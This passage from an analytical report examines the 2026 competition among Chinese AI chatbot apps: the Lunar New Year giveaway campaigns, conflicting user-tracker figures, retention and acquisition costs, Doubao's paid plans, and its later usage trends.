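| Baidu, Ernie | 26 January to 12 March | Cash | 0.5 |

Tencent came closest to repeating its 2015 success. Users who updated to the latest version of Yuanbao could win cash, withdraw it to their WeChat wallets and share links that gave money to others. They earned extra draws by completing small tasks, such as making a picture with AI. Tencent counted more than 3.6 billion draws and over a billion AI creations, according to Deep News' *AI Giants Battle for Supremacy During Spring Festival* (2026). Caixin's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026) reports that Tencent also advertised in the countryside with loudspeaker trucks and slogans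 painted on walls.

On 4 February WeChat blocked links to Yuanbao's giveaway, although Tencent owns both apps. It also blocked links to Qwen's and Baidu's promotions. WeChat said that people share cash links so often that they become a nuisance, according to Chen (2026), in *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages*. Tencent relaunched its offer with passwords in place of links. The block removed the easiest way for the giveaways to spread among relatives, which had been the strength of the 2015 campaign.

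Alibaba pledged 3 billion yuan ($432 million), three times Tencent's amount, to get people used to shopping through a chatbot. Anyone who downloaded Qwen received a 25-yuan coupon for milk tea or holiday goods from Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's rapid delivery service. The coupon had no minimum order, so it could cover the full price of a drink. Users told Qwen what they wanted, chose from the nearby shops it suggested and paid through Alipay without leaving the app.

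The coupons attracted more people than Alibaba had prepared for. On 6 February, it gave away coupons for over a million milk teas in less than three hours, and users in several parts of China could not open the campaign page. Some tea shops could not keep up with the orders. Alibaba also rewarded users for each friend they persuaded to download the app, and those who brought in three friends in a day entered a draw for prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. A second round, with cash prizes of up to 2,888 yuan, began on 13 February.

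By the start of February, ByteDance had secured a part in the Spring Festival Gala, the variety show that China Central Television (CCTV) broadcasts on Lunar New Year's Eve (16 February), but had announced no cash giveaway. Volcano Engine was officially the show's AI cloud partner, but viewers saw far more of Doubao, according to Caixin's *ByteDance’s Doubao Dominates Spring Festival Gala With 1.9 Billion AI Interactions* (2026). The app appeared in slogans and comedy sketches, and viewers could use it to translate song lyrics or look up the background to a performance. When a host invited viewers to join an interactive segment, the load on ByteDance's models rose to 63.3 billion tokens in a minute.

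ByteDance reported 1.9 billion AI interactions, which Pan and Goh attributed to the hours of the show and Nikkei Asia to the whole day. QuestMobile counted 144.5 million people who opened Doubao on 16 February, which works out to about 13 interactions each. These included making more than 50 million festive profile pictures and 100 million greetings. Neither report defined an interaction, so the total shows that the audience was active but can't be compared with use of another chatbot.

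Morgan Stanley estimated that the four companies spent more than 8 billion yuan, or over $1.1 billion. Its estimates for each company add up to exactly 8 billion, but two of them are minimums. The largest, for Alibaba, multiplies about 200 million orders by 25 yuan. This assumes every order used a full coupon, which would overstate the cost if some people paid for their own orders. The estimate for ByteDance starts from prizes worth about 1.5 billion yuan, or 15,000 yuan each. Neither Wallstreetcn article gives a price for the gala partnership. Nikkei Asia described all 8 billion as spending on red envelopes, but Morgan Stanley's total also includes coupons, media exposure and promotion inside the companies' other apps.

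### The peaks in daily users

Qwen grew fastest. QuestMobile counted about 7 million daily users just before the campaign, 58.5 million on its first day and 73.5 million on 7 February. Doubao had between 81 and 84 million users a day that week, so Qwen came within roughly 10 million of it for a day. Doubao then widened its lead, growing from about 84 million on 10 February to 144.5 million on the night of the gala. Yuanbao peaked at 40.5 million the same day.

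Shi and Guo (2026), analysts at the Japanese bank Nomura, published QuestMobile's monthly averages in *Monthly App Tracker*. A single exceptional day distorts these averages much less than it distorts daily peaks. The table combines them with the daily peaks from both trackers. The January figures, except Qwen's, are calculated backwards from the gains Shi and Guo reported.

| App | QuestMobile, average DAU in January (millions) | QuestMobile, peak DAU | QuestMobile, average DAU in February | AICPB, peak DAU |
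|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 74.5 | 144.5 on 16 February | 95.8 | Over 100 |
| Qwen | 5.7 | 73.5 on 7 February | 38 | 30 |
| Yuanbao | 7.0 | 40.5 on 16 February | 17.2 | 50 |
| Ernie | 0.6 | 0.8 in mid-February | 0.69 | – |

The trackers disagree most about Qwen. AICPB's figure for Qwen's peak was less than half of QuestMobile's, and AICPB dated the peak to New Year's Eve, nine days later than QuestMobile did. AICPB therefore ranked Qwen last of the three large apps, while QuestMobile ranked it second by both peak and February average. MoonFox agreed with AICPB that Yuanbao was second over the holiday. AICPB's and QuestMobile's counts were already far apart before the campaigns, and neither tracker has explained why.

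Alibaba's order count gives some support to QuestMobile. The company counted about 120 million orders from 6 to 12 February, or roughly 17 million a day. QuestMobile classed 14.8 million of Qwen's users as participants in the campaign on the first day and 19.7 million on the second, about what one would expect if most people placed one order. AICPB's count of at most 30 million users a day isn't impossible, but it would mean that more than half of them placed an order on an average day that week.

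According to QuestMobile's participation data, about 54 million people opened Qwen on 7 February without taking part in the promotion. At most 7 million or so of them were regular users. Many of the rest presumably came because of the publicity about Qwen's free tea, then looked around, failed to load the campaign page, or saved their coupon for another day. Qwen was the subject of 190 trending topics on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, between 1 and 18 February, compared with 53 for Yuanbao and 42 for Doubao.

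Doubao averaged 95.8 million daily users in February, below the 100 million often cited in coverage of Doubao 2.0, even though the month included the Lunar New Year gala.

Baidu gained little from its 500 million yuan giveaway. Ernie's daily audience peaked at 826,000, about 200,000 above its average for the year, and fell by 18% the following week. The whole budget works out to 2,500 yuan for each of those 200,000 people, though this overstates what Baidu spent on them, because it also distributed the money through its search app, which has an AI assistant, according to the Asia Society. The search app's audience shrank every week during the promotion. Like ByteDance, Baidu had a part in a televised gala, but Baidu's was on Beijing's regional station, which had a much smaller audience than CCTV.

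### Less time per user

The new users spent less time in the apps than existing users, so the average time per user fell. Wallstreetcn reported the following figures from Morgan Stanley's review, in minutes per user per day.

| App | Before the campaigns | 2–8 February | 9–15 February | 16–22 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 10.2 | – | – | 8.7 |
| Yuanbao | About 9.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
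| Qwen | 6.3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Yuanbao's starting figure is calculated from a reported fall of about 32%. Doubao's average fell by only 15%, although its audience grew by tens of millions. Qwen's fell by about half. Morgan Stanley concluded that Qwen's visitors came to collect coupons and place orders, and Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026) described the basis for keeping them as weak.

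Time spent is a poor way to compare Doubao and Qwen. Someone who chats with Doubao for ten minutes may be enjoying it, while someone who needs ten minutes to order tea through Qwen is probably annoyed. Alibaba built the ordering feature to be quick, so a user who finishes in three minutes has used it as intended.

Total use can also rise while the average falls. Before the campaign, 7 million people spent 6.3 minutes a day in Qwen, for a total of 44 million minutes. If about 40 million people used it on a typical day in the week of the gala, at 3 minutes each, the total was 120 million minutes. If the original users kept their old habits, the newcomers averaged about 2.3 minutes a day. That is enough time to place an order but not to have much of a conversation, so Morgan Stanley was probably right about what most of them were doing.

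### Who stayed after the holiday

All the apps lost users after 16 February, and the trackers agree that Yuanbao fell the most and Qwen the least. QuestMobile's daily user count for Yuanbao dropped almost to its level before the campaign. Yuanbao had briefly ranked first among free iPhone apps when the giveaway began, but it was 25th when Deep News checked the chart, with Doubao first and Qwen second.

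The monthly averages give a rough idea of how many users the other two kept. Qwen started February at about 7 million and averaged 38 million over the month, so it must have averaged about 45 million from 6 February onwards. That period includes the peak, and the audience was shrinking by the end of the month, so about 40 million is a reasonable estimate for late February. AICPB's count was lower, as usual, but at 22 million on 21 February it was still nearly three-quarters of its peak.

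By the same method, if Doubao had about 82 million daily users in the first ten days of February, it needed to average about 103 million over the other 18 days to reach its monthly figure. Leaving out the night of the gala lowers this average to about 101 million. Doubao may therefore have kept as many as 20 million new daily users, though the days on either side of the gala were probably busy too, and the app was already growing before its campaign began.

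AICPB and Morgan Stanley both ranked Qwen first for retention but disagreed about the reason. AICPB thought users stayed because they liked the app, and credited its focus on "practical, everyday use cases". Morgan Stanley warned that the result was partly artificial. Alibaba had planned for its coupons to expire on 23 February but extended them to 28 February and then to 3 March, so anyone with an unspent 25-yuan coupon still had a reason to open the app. AICPB published its data on 25 February and Wallstreetcn reported the bank's review on the day the coupons expired, so neither covers how people used Qwen afterwards.

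Alibaba's own order data favour the sceptics. Orders fell from about 17 million a day in the first week to about 7 million a day between 12 and 23 February, even though people could still use coupons. About half of all orders may have been for drinks, since customers bought 102 million cups of milk tea, fruit tea and coffee. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver whom NPR interviewed, ordered one free milk tea through Qwen and then went back to Doubao, which he preferred.

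Other data suggest that the campaign also attracted people without a favourite chatbot and people who wanted more than free tea. Nearly half of the orders came from counties and rural areas, and more than 4 million customers were aged 60 or over. Bookings rose from the month before by 540% for flights, 161% for hotels and 2,429% for tourist attraction tickets. A 25-yuan coupon pays for very little of a flight, so these customers probably wanted the service as well as the discount. However, Alibaba did not publish the number of bookings, so their scale is unclear, and people travel more at the New Year anyway.

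Later reports tend to describe the results as disappointing but give few numbers. At the end of March, NPR cited online news reports that daily use had fallen back since the holiday. In August, Yicai's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (2026) reported that traffic had faded almost as quickly as it arrived and that retention was far below expectations, citing the apps' falling app store rankings. But those rankings measure new downloads, which must fall once a campaign has persuaded most of the people it can reach, even if every new user stays.

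Monthly counts are better evidence, and they favour Qwen. QuestMobile counted 166 million monthly Qwen users in March and 167 million in May. Some of the March users may have opened the app only to spend a coupon in the first three days of the month, but the coupons had expired long before May. The campaign thus gave Alibaba a much larger audience for at least three months. That audience did not necessarily include 40 million daily users, since monthly totals also count occasional users.

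### What Alibaba paid for each user it kept

A rough price for Qwen's new daily users can be found by dividing the campaign's cost by the number who remained:

cost per user kept = spending ÷ (daily users after − daily users before).

The spending figure is Morgan Stanley's minimum of 5 billion yuan. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, and the press reported two versions of QuestMobile's count.

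| Source of the starting figure | DAU before (millions) | DAU after (millions) | Users kept (millions) | Cost per user kept (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestMobile, in Reuters | 7 | 40 | 33 | 152 |
| QuestMobile, in Wallstreetcn | 17 | 40 | 23 | 217 |
| AICPB | 10 at most | 22 | 12 | 417 |

QuestMobile's lower starting figure is almost certainly right, since it is close to Shi and Guo's January average of 5.7 million and the 17 million is probably a weekly count. On QuestMobile's data, each additional daily user cost Alibaba about 152 yuan ($22), about the value of six coupons. If Alibaba spent only the 3 billion yuan it had announced, the cost was about 91 yuan per user.

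These prices probably understate the cost of gaining a lasting user, because the 40 million still includes people with coupons to spend. If half of the 33 million later stopped using Qwen every day, the cost per remaining user would double to about 300 yuan. On the other hand, the coupons also brought customers to Alibaba's delivery, travel and ticket services, and the campaign ran across Taobao, Tmall, Alipay and other Alibaba apps as well as Qwen. If Alibaba would have subsidised food delivery over the holiday anyway, only part of the 5 billion yuan should count as the cost of promoting Qwen.

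ByteDance may have paid less per user. If it spent 1.5 billion yuan and kept 20 million more daily users, each cost 75 yuan. The true cost was higher, because the spending figure is a minimum and the user figure is close to a maximum. The same calculation isn't meaningful for Tencent, because Yuanbao kept almost none of its new users.

### The ranking in March

Doubao was still well ahead a month after the holiday. In March, QuestMobile counted 345 million monthly users for Doubao, 166 million for Qwen and 127 million for DeepSeek. Yuanbao was fourth. Tencent had announced 114 million monthly users for it in February.

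Qwen gained 126 million users in the first quarter and Doubao 100 million, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Plans Subscriptions for AI Chatbot Doubao* (2026). If both are net gains, Doubao had about 245 million monthly users in December and Qwen about 40 million. Doubao's audience was then six times the size of Qwen's, but only about twice the size by March. The gap in users narrowed much less, from 205 million to 179 million, because Doubao also gained users over the holiday.

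The holiday campaigns explain a good part of Doubao's growth in the first quarter but not its lead, which was wider in December, before they began. *China's AI app market* (Zhu, 2026) attributes the lead largely to the campaigns. The campaigns did change the ranking below Doubao, where Qwen overtook DeepSeek. DeepSeek took little part in them, and its monthly audience barely grew between January and March.

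## April to June 2026: what free users cost and the first paid plans

Doubao had 345 million monthly users in March 2026. Its revenue was less than 1 million yuan (about $147,000) a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to Sixth Tone's *Bot for Profit*. That is less than a tenth of a yuan per user per month. Every question also cost ByteDance money to answer, and in June the company began selling subscriptions.

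### Why a chatbot user costs more than a video viewer

ByteDance grew rich on products that become cheaper to run per person as their audience grows. Douyin can send the same video to ten people or ten million, and each extra viewer adds a little data traffic and sees some advertisements. But a chatbot computes each reply for one person, token by token, on expensive chips, so every extra question needs more computing.

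Chatbot answers get cheaper because one chip can work on many people's questions together and engineers keep finding ways to get the same answer with less computing, but the cost of an answer doesn't come close to zero. 虎嗅网's *字节开始跟你算账了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, therefore went too far in concluding that chatbots have no economies of scale at all. Twice as many users with the same habits cost roughly twice as much, so Li Chengdong, a consultant quoted in AFP's *ByteDance rolls out paid subscriptions for China’s largest AI chatbot* (2026), also exaggerated when he said that computing costs rise "exponentially" with the number of users.

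Costs rise faster than the number of users when each user also asks for more. An agent that researches a topic and writes a report has to read web pages, plan, use other software and check its work. This can need hundreds of times as much computing as an ordinary chat, according to the China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) article *天下没有完全免费的豆包* (2026).

### 120 trillion tokens a day

Volcano Engine regularly announces how many tokens the Doubao models process. The table lists these figures alongside the app's monthly users. The user counts come from ByteDance for May 2024 and from QuestMobile after that. December's count is calculated backward from later growth.

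| Month | Tokens a day, all Doubao models (trillions) | App's MAU (millions) | Tokens a day per monthly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0.12 | 26 | 4,600 |
| December 2025 | 60 | 245 | 245,000 |
| March 2026 | 120 | 345 | 348,000 |
| June 2026 | 180 | 382 | 471,000 |

The lowest token count dates from May 2024, as 虎嗅网 reported. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance’s AI subscription gamble* dated it to May 2025, which would mean a thousandfold rise in under a year. 虎嗅网 also reported that the June 2026 total was just over ten times the total a year earlier.

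The last column shows why these numbers are a poor guide to the app. The June figure of 471,000 tokens a day is roughly a long novel daily for every person who opened Doubao that month, including those who asked it one question. People can't be chatting that much, so most of the tokens must come from elsewhere, such as businesses that pay for the models according to how much they use them. Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the calls that Chinese companies made to large models on public clouds in 2025, according to data from the research firm IDC that Cheng reported in *Doubao prepares paid subscriptions as ByteDance seeks AI returns*.

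Estimates of what Doubao costs to run vary enormously, partly because several ignore this. The Beijing Daily (北京日报), in *豆包拟推付费订阅服务 大模型将告别免费时代？* (2026), based its estimate on the prices that Volcano Engine charges developers. Lv cited the data firm Xsignal in *ByteDance's AI App Doubao to Launch Paid Professional Version*, and 虎嗅网 collected two more estimates.

| Who made the estimate | Basis | Cost (million yuan a day) |
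|---|---|---|
| Xsignal, in Lv | 8 billion yuan a year for processing tokens | 22 |
| Zhang Xiaorong, a technology researcher, in 中国新闻周刊 | 180 trillion tokens a day | Tens of millions |
| 北京日报 | Text answers only, at developer prices | Tens of millions |
| Guolian and Minsheng, two Chinese brokerages, in 虎嗅网 | Doubao's cheapest model | 130–240 |
| A breakdown circulating on CSDN, a programmers' site, in 虎嗅网 | 180 trillion tokens at 4 yuan per million | 720 |

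The highest figure is 33 times the lowest. It is also the least believable as a cost of the free app, because it includes tokens used by all customers of the models, not just Doubao's users. It also assumes a cost of 4 yuan per million tokens, which looks high. Volcano Engine sold an earlier model, Doubao 1.6, for 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens. At a cost of 4 yuan, it would have lost money on those sales unless output made up at least 44% of all tokens.

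Xsignal's cost estimate of 22 million yuan a day may be too low, because Xsignal separately put chips and computing at tens of billions of yuan a year. Even the lower figure is more than 20 times what the app earned.

### Spending more on AI and less on promotion

中国新闻周刊 cited a report that ByteDance had raised its planned AI capital spending for 2026 to more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion), at least 25% above an earlier plan. Cheng cited a later Bloomberg report that the company was considering spending up to $70 billion. ByteDance did not confirm that amount, according to *豆包将推付费版，第三方称上月月活首次下滑* (2026) in 第一财经, the Chinese edition of Yicai. The money is for data centres and chips that serve all of ByteDance's AI, including its video models and Volcano Engine's customers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is a cost of Doubao.

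Several reports linked this spending to a fall of more than 70% in ByteDance's 2025 net profit, to about $9 billion by Lv's account. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, objected that investment in new businesses was only part of the reason. According to 虎嗅网's *豆包收费，哪来的底气？* (2026), he said the figure followed international accounting rules and also reflected changes in preferred shares and option costs, which have little to do with how the business is running.

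Cheng, citing 36Kr, reported that ByteDance had cut promotional spending on Doubao at the start of 2026 because of computing costs, and that the slower growth that followed was partly intentional. The timing is odd, since ByteDance gave away prizes worth about 1.5 billion yuan in February. Perhaps it treated the Lunar New Year gala as an exception and cut its everyday advertising. Technology analyst Poe Zhao told the South China Morning Post that an additional free user was worth less and less to ByteDance but still cost as much to serve, which would be a reason for such a cut.

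### The paid plans

The prices became public on 4 May, when ByteDance added three subscriptions to Doubao's page in Apple's App Store. At first the company said only that it was testing extra services and would keep a free version. On 1 June it began testing the plans with some users, and on 3 June it promised that search, writing, image generation, and voice and video chat would stay free. Subscriptions went on sale on 24 June, a day after ByteDance released the Doubao 2.1 model family.

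AFP called Doubao the first major Chinese chatbot to charge, but *豆包收费背后* (路, 2026) points out that Baidu began selling a professional version of Ernie for 59.9 yuan a month in November 2023. Baidu made Ernie free in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi was already charging from 49 yuan a month. Caixin noted that no Chinese AI company had managed to support itself on consumer subscriptions alone.

| Plan | Monthly price (yuan) | Annual price (yuan) | Allowance for the main work features |
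|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0 | 0 | Enough for everyday use, according to ByteDance |
| Standard | 68 | 688 | At least 5 times the free plan's |
| Enhanced | 200 | 2,048 | 4 times Standard's |
| Premium | 500 | 5,088 | 10 times Standard's |

Subscribers paid mainly for larger allowances. These covered an "expert mode" for hard questions and tools that make slides and spreadsheets, according to 杨 (2026) in *豆包专业版开启灰度测试，高级版年费5088元*. Subscribers also got priority at busy times, and the top plan added early access to new features. Enhanced and Premium both cost 50 yuan for each Standard-sized allowance, so Premium offered no further discount to the heaviest users.

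Subscribers also got a more capable model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, while free users had 2.1 Turbo, according to 凤凰网财经's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026). With 2.1 Pro, Doubao could act as an agent, operating the user's computer and web browser and running tasks on a schedule, as Jiemian's *ByteDance launches paid Doubao Pro plans with AI agent capabilities* described. Subscribers could ask it to organise the files on a laptop or build a website. University students who verified their identity paid 38 yuan a month for the Standard plan, for up to six months.

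Early customers had mixed experiences. A blogger whom 路 interviewed used the Standard plan to collect and analyse articles from competing accounts. It was several times faster than the free version and she found no mistakes, but she used up her allowance after a few spreadsheets and had to wait hours for more. During the June test, a user of the Enhanced plan, which costs 200 yuan a month, complained to the magazine China Entrepreneur about evening queues of more than two minutes, according to an article that 虎嗅网 republished.

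ByteDance named the functions that would stay free, and at the launch it said free users would keep getting new models, but it did not guarantee how many pictures they could make or how long they would wait. 凤凰网财经 asked whether ByteDance would gradually move more features into the paid plans. Li Si, a student who spoke to Sixth Tone before the launch, thought Doubao had already become slower and more forgetful. This is only one person's impression, and a former ByteDance intern told the same reporter that making the free product worse would be "like shooting themselves in the foot".

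### What users said about paying

The paid plans were unpopular online. A Weibo topic about them drew 370 million views, and in one of the most-liked comments, a user promised to uninstall the app for good.

The South China Morning Post interviewed 12 AI users in mainland China, and 10 were reluctant to pay, citing the prices and Doubao's weak performance at work tasks. One of the other two, a marketing professional in Guangzhou, would consider paying if the paid features were good enough. The newspaper did not explain how it chose the 12, and it spoke to them before ByteDance published full details of the plans. It disclosed that its owner is Alibaba, which makes the rival Qwen app.

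The other was an online vote in May, when the plans were still a rumour to many people. A Weibo blogger asked followers whether they would be willing to pay. About 91,000 people took part and 88,000, or 97%, voted no, according to 虎嗅网. The result isn't necessarily representative, because the voters were Weibo users who saw the question and cared enough to answer, and people angry about a charge are more likely to do that than people who don't mind. Voting no also didn't mean giving up Doubao, since people could keep using it for free.

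Even if both results held for all Doubao users, they would not be bad news for ByteDance. Morgan Stanley expected 0.3% to 3% of Chinese chatbot users to pay, compared with about 5% for American chatbots. If 97% of Doubao's users refused to pay, the other 3% would put it at the top of that range, with more than 10 million subscribers. Neither the interviews nor the vote could show how many people would stop using the free app.

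### The disputed decline in May

The tracker AICPB reported in early June that Doubao had lost about 6.1 million monthly users in May, a fall of 1.81% to 330 million and its first since its large-scale growth began. According to Hong, AICPB's founder, Li Bangzhu, called the drop a worrying signal and suggested that ByteDance was charging too early. Lv wrote that speculation about the charges had "triggered" the drop.

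QuestMobile found that Doubao's monthly users rose by more than 20 million between March and May, rather than declining. The table gives both trackers' figures in millions. AICPB's counts for Doubao in March and Qwen in April are calculated from its growth rates.

| App | Tracker | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | AICPB | 331 | 336 | 330 |
| Doubao | QuestMobile | 345 | – | More than 365 |
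| Qwen | AICPB | – | 220 | 234 |
| Qwen | QuestMobile | 166 | – | 167 |

The trackers disagree about Qwen as well. AICPB reported that Qwen, Alibaba's free app, gained more than 13 million users in the month that Doubao lost 6 million, which would fit users leaving Doubao for a free rival. QuestMobile reported that Qwen's user numbers were flat while Doubao's grew, so only AICPB's figures support that explanation.

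A change of 1.81% is also very small for an outside estimate. The two firms' March figures for Doubao differed by 4%. A tracker that consistently undercounts users can still get the direction of change right, but neither firm publishes a margin of error, so it is unclear whether AICPB's figures are precise enough to detect a loss of this size.

If the drop was real, the prices in the App Store may not have caused it. Nobody could buy a subscription in May, and ByteDance had not announced any new limits on the free app. ByteDance had also cut its promotion, so fewer new users were replacing those who normally leave. AICPB had already found growth of only 1.5% in April.

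Some later coverage combined the two trackers' numbers. 路 wrote that Doubao lost 6.1 million users in May and then rebounded to a record 382 million in June, but the first number is AICPB's and the second is QuestMobile's. Together they imply that Doubao gained 52 million users in a month, which neither firm reported. 路's conclusion that charging had not reduced the audience is still reasonable based on QuestMobile's data alone, though the June count includes only one week of paid plans.

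### The record of 178 million

QuestMobile also reported a record of 178 million active users for Doubao on 25 June, the day after subscriptions went on sale. The English translation of its report labels them monthly users, which can't be right because QuestMobile's monthly count was already 345 million in March. Its ranking for the first half of the year put Doubao at 382 million, according to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026).

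The number can't be weekly either, because QuestMobile had counted 253 million weekly users during the week of the New Year gala. It makes sense as a daily count, since it is 23% above the 144.5 million people who opened Doubao on the night of the gala, the previous high, which QuestMobile reported in February.

The Chinese business publication LatePost had reported on 16 June that Doubao had more than 200 million daily users, at least 12% above QuestMobile's record nine days later. ByteDance insiders' figures for Doubao's daily users were also higher than QuestMobile's in the winter, so LatePost may have got its number from the company.

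People did not abandon Doubao as soon as it began charging, but that doesn't mean they welcomed the plans. News of the launch probably brought in some curious visitors. Chinese provinces also usually publish university entrance exam results in the last week of June, when many school-leavers want advice on where to apply, and some may have asked Doubao.

### How much subscriptions could earn

A simple formula gives the likely scale of the revenue:

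annual revenue = monthly users × share who pay × annual price.

If 0.3% of 345 million monthly users paid 688 yuan for a year of the Standard plan, ByteDance would have about 1.04 million subscribers and receive 712 million yuan, or a little over $100 million. Morgan Stanley's estimates ranged from $101 million to $1.5 billion, with the upper end assuming 525 million monthly users and a paying share of 3%. The same calculation gives almost the same upper figure, so the bank seems to have assumed that every subscriber would buy the cheapest plan by the year.

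Actual revenue per subscriber could be higher or lower. Some customers pay 200 or 500 yuan a month, while students pay 38. Zhao told the South China Morning Post that Chinese consumers tend to subscribe for one month when they need it for a project and then cancel.

At the low end, subscriptions would bring in about 2 million yuan a day. That would roughly triple the app's income but cover less than a tenth of even Xsignal's estimate of the cost of processing tokens. Covering that estimate would take about 11.6 million Standard subscribers, or 3.4% of the March audience. ChatGPT had 55 million paying users in early 2026, about 6% of its weekly audience, but it had been selling subscriptions for three years to people more used to paying for software. Subscribers also use more computing than other users, so much of what they pay covers the cost of their own answers.

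ByteDance apparently did not expect quick profits. Cheng reported that it set no target for the share of paying users in 2026 and regarded the year as preparation for returns from 2027. By late July it had not disclosed its number of subscribers. Companies may prove better customers than consumers. In November ByteDance announced that Doubao Work, an office product launched in August, was earning more than 2 billion yuan a year from business clients, according to 吕 (2026), in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*. That is almost three times the low estimate for consumer subscriptions.

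### Shopping as the other source of income

Advertising pays for most of ByteDance's free products but is a poor fit for a chatbot, because people who ask for advice may distrust a recommendation that someone has paid for. Cheng reported that ByteDance tested advertisements in Doubao on a small scale in late 2025 and held back from a wider release because the ads spoiled the experience.

Commissions on sales through links to Douyin's mall were easier to fit into Doubao, because it answered the user's question before showing any products. In early June ByteDance gave all users a feature called "ask Doubao before you buy", which let them order from Douyin's shops without leaving the app. It was at first the second shortcut on the screen, ahead of phone calls, but within days ByteDance had moved it to ninth place, where phone users had to swipe through three screens to find it, according to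 虎嗅网. The move suggests that ByteDance was not pleased with the results.

Cheng cited an unnamed source for a more favourable figure, a conversion rate of more than 3% since April. The rate covers people who tapped a product card and finished viewing the product's page, but it is unclear whether they then bought anything. If they did, Doubao's rate was close to the 3% to 4% average that 虎嗅网 gave for shopping websites and well above that of ChatGPT, where fewer than 1% of users tapped the buy button. Revenue can't be estimated from the rate without knowing how many people saw the cards.

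ByteDance has advantages that OpenAI lacked. Douyin already has merchants, payments and customer service, so Doubao only has to bring in buyers. According to Cheng, ByteDance planned to subsidise purchases in the third quarter to send more Doubao users to Douyin's mall, which would cost money before it earned any. Alibaba has the same advantages with Taobao, which it connected to Qwen on 11 May.

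Merchants had also begun trying to influence what Doubao recommends. Zhang Dongqing, the founder of a marketing company, told China Entrepreneur, in the article 虎嗅网 republished, that the company was testing a service that rewrites product descriptions and adjusts pictures to make the chatbot more likely to choose a seller's products. If many sellers do this, users could lose trust in Doubao's shopping advice, which ByteDance tried to protect by holding back advertisements.

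## July to December 2026: more users, less frequent use

In QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of 2026, Doubao had 382 million monthly users, Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million. These are probably June figures, although press reports dated them to both May and June. TechNode listed them beside a May total for all AI-native apps, but also reported that Doubao had gained 13.78 million users in June. Subtracting that gain from 382 million leaves about 368 million for May, which is consistent with QuestMobile's earlier count of more than 365 million for that month. If 382 million were the May figure, Doubao would have had about 396 million users in June, a number that appears in no report of the ranking.

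Doubao ranked 16th among all Chinese apps, according to 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). It was still far behind tenth-placed QQ, Tencent's older messaging app, which had 627 million users.

The other trackers also ranked Doubao first but gave different user counts. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports that Xsignal counted 528 million users in June.

| Tracker | Month | Doubao (millions) | Qwen (millions) | Doubao as a multiple of Qwen |
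|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICPB | May 2026 | 330 | 234 | 1.4 |
| QuestMobile | June 2026 | 382 | 167 | 2.3 |
| Xsignal | June 2026 | 528 | More than 200 | At most 2.6 |

Xsignal's figure for Doubao includes users of its website, but they are very unlikely to account for the whole gap of 146 million. QuestMobile counted only 172 million users of all AI websites on computers in May, so about 85% of them would have had to use Doubao's site without having its app. Xsignal also counted far more Qwen users than QuestMobile did in December 2025, so its method probably gives higher counts in general.

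杜 and 罗 also published a monthly ranking of AI apps by the attention they receive in Chinese media. Doubao led it for nine months until March 2026, and then Qwen took first place. Doubao ranked third in May and June, but its audience still grew to a record in June.

### The rules on human-like AI

New Chinese rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July, and Doubao and Qwen withdrew their user-made characters that day. Users had set up these chatbots inside the apps, for example by giving them a name, a personality and a way of speaking. Doubao's other functions continued as before.

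The rules concern AI that imitates a person and forms an emotional connection with the user. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft that required companies to make clear that the user was talking to a machine, to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and to watch for signs of dependence. Children needed a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship.

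A company can adapt one assistant to such requirements fairly easily, but checking user-created characters is much harder because any of them might play a devoted girlfriend or encourage someone to stay online all night. Some had also caused controversy for other reasons, such as predicting gambling results or producing nude images from photos of clothed people. ByteDance and Alibaba presumably decided that removing the characters was safer and cheaper than supervising them.

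Nobody has published a measurement of how the withdrawal affected use of Doubao. It could have lowered average use noticeably even if few people used the characters, because someone attached to an AI companion may talk to it at length every day. Average use of Doubao fell by about 11 minutes per user per month between June and September. If 1% of users had each spent 37 minutes a day with a character and then stopped, that alone would account for the drop. This is only an illustration, since ByteDance has not disclosed how many people used the characters. Weekly figures for July would be the best test, because any effect of the rules should appear suddenly in the middle of the month.

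### 419 million users in September

Doubao had 419 million users in September, according to QuestMobile's autumn report, published on 3 November. That was 37 million more than in June and about 2.4 times the 172 million of September 2025. Doubao had gained the same number between March and June, so its growth had not slowed in absolute terms.

The June and September figures may not be comparable. The autumn report describes the 419 million as "de-duplicated total users", and 凤凰网 noted that its company-wide totals combine apps with mini programs. If the figures for single apps also include mini programs, part of Doubao's growth could come from the change of method. The effect is probably small, because Douyin had 1.029 billion users in both reports.

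Several headlines about the autumn report focused on Hongguo overtaking Doubao. Hongguo is ByteDance's free app for short dramas, which are serials with episodes of a minute or two. It had 430 million users in September, up from 236 million a year earlier and 122 million in September 2024, according to 财新网's *QuestMobile报告：红果短剧用户量达4.3亿 超越豆包* (2026). Doubao fell from ByteDance's second-largest app to its third-largest, but it remained the largest AI-native app.

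People spend little time with chatbots compared with short-drama apps such as Hongguo. Total time spent in short-drama apps rose by 13.3 billion hours and in short-video apps by 5.7 billion, according to 金融界's *市场研究机构：9月红果用户数量超越豆包* (2026). AI apps came third, with an increase of 978 million hours. The average Chinese mobile internet user spent 189.8 hours on their phone in September, while the average Doubao user spent just over two hours in Doubao.

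### Fewer uses per user

In September, Doubao's users opened the app less often and spent less time in it than in June, while DeepSeek's users did the opposite. The September figures in the table come from 李 (2026), *AI入口大战，QuestMobile：豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次、时长第一*, a news item in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. The June figures are calculated from the percentage changes given there.

| Per user per month | June | September | Change |
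|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, times opened | 76.7 | 72.0 | −6.1% |
| DeepSeek, times opened | 62.3 | 65.9 | +5.8% |
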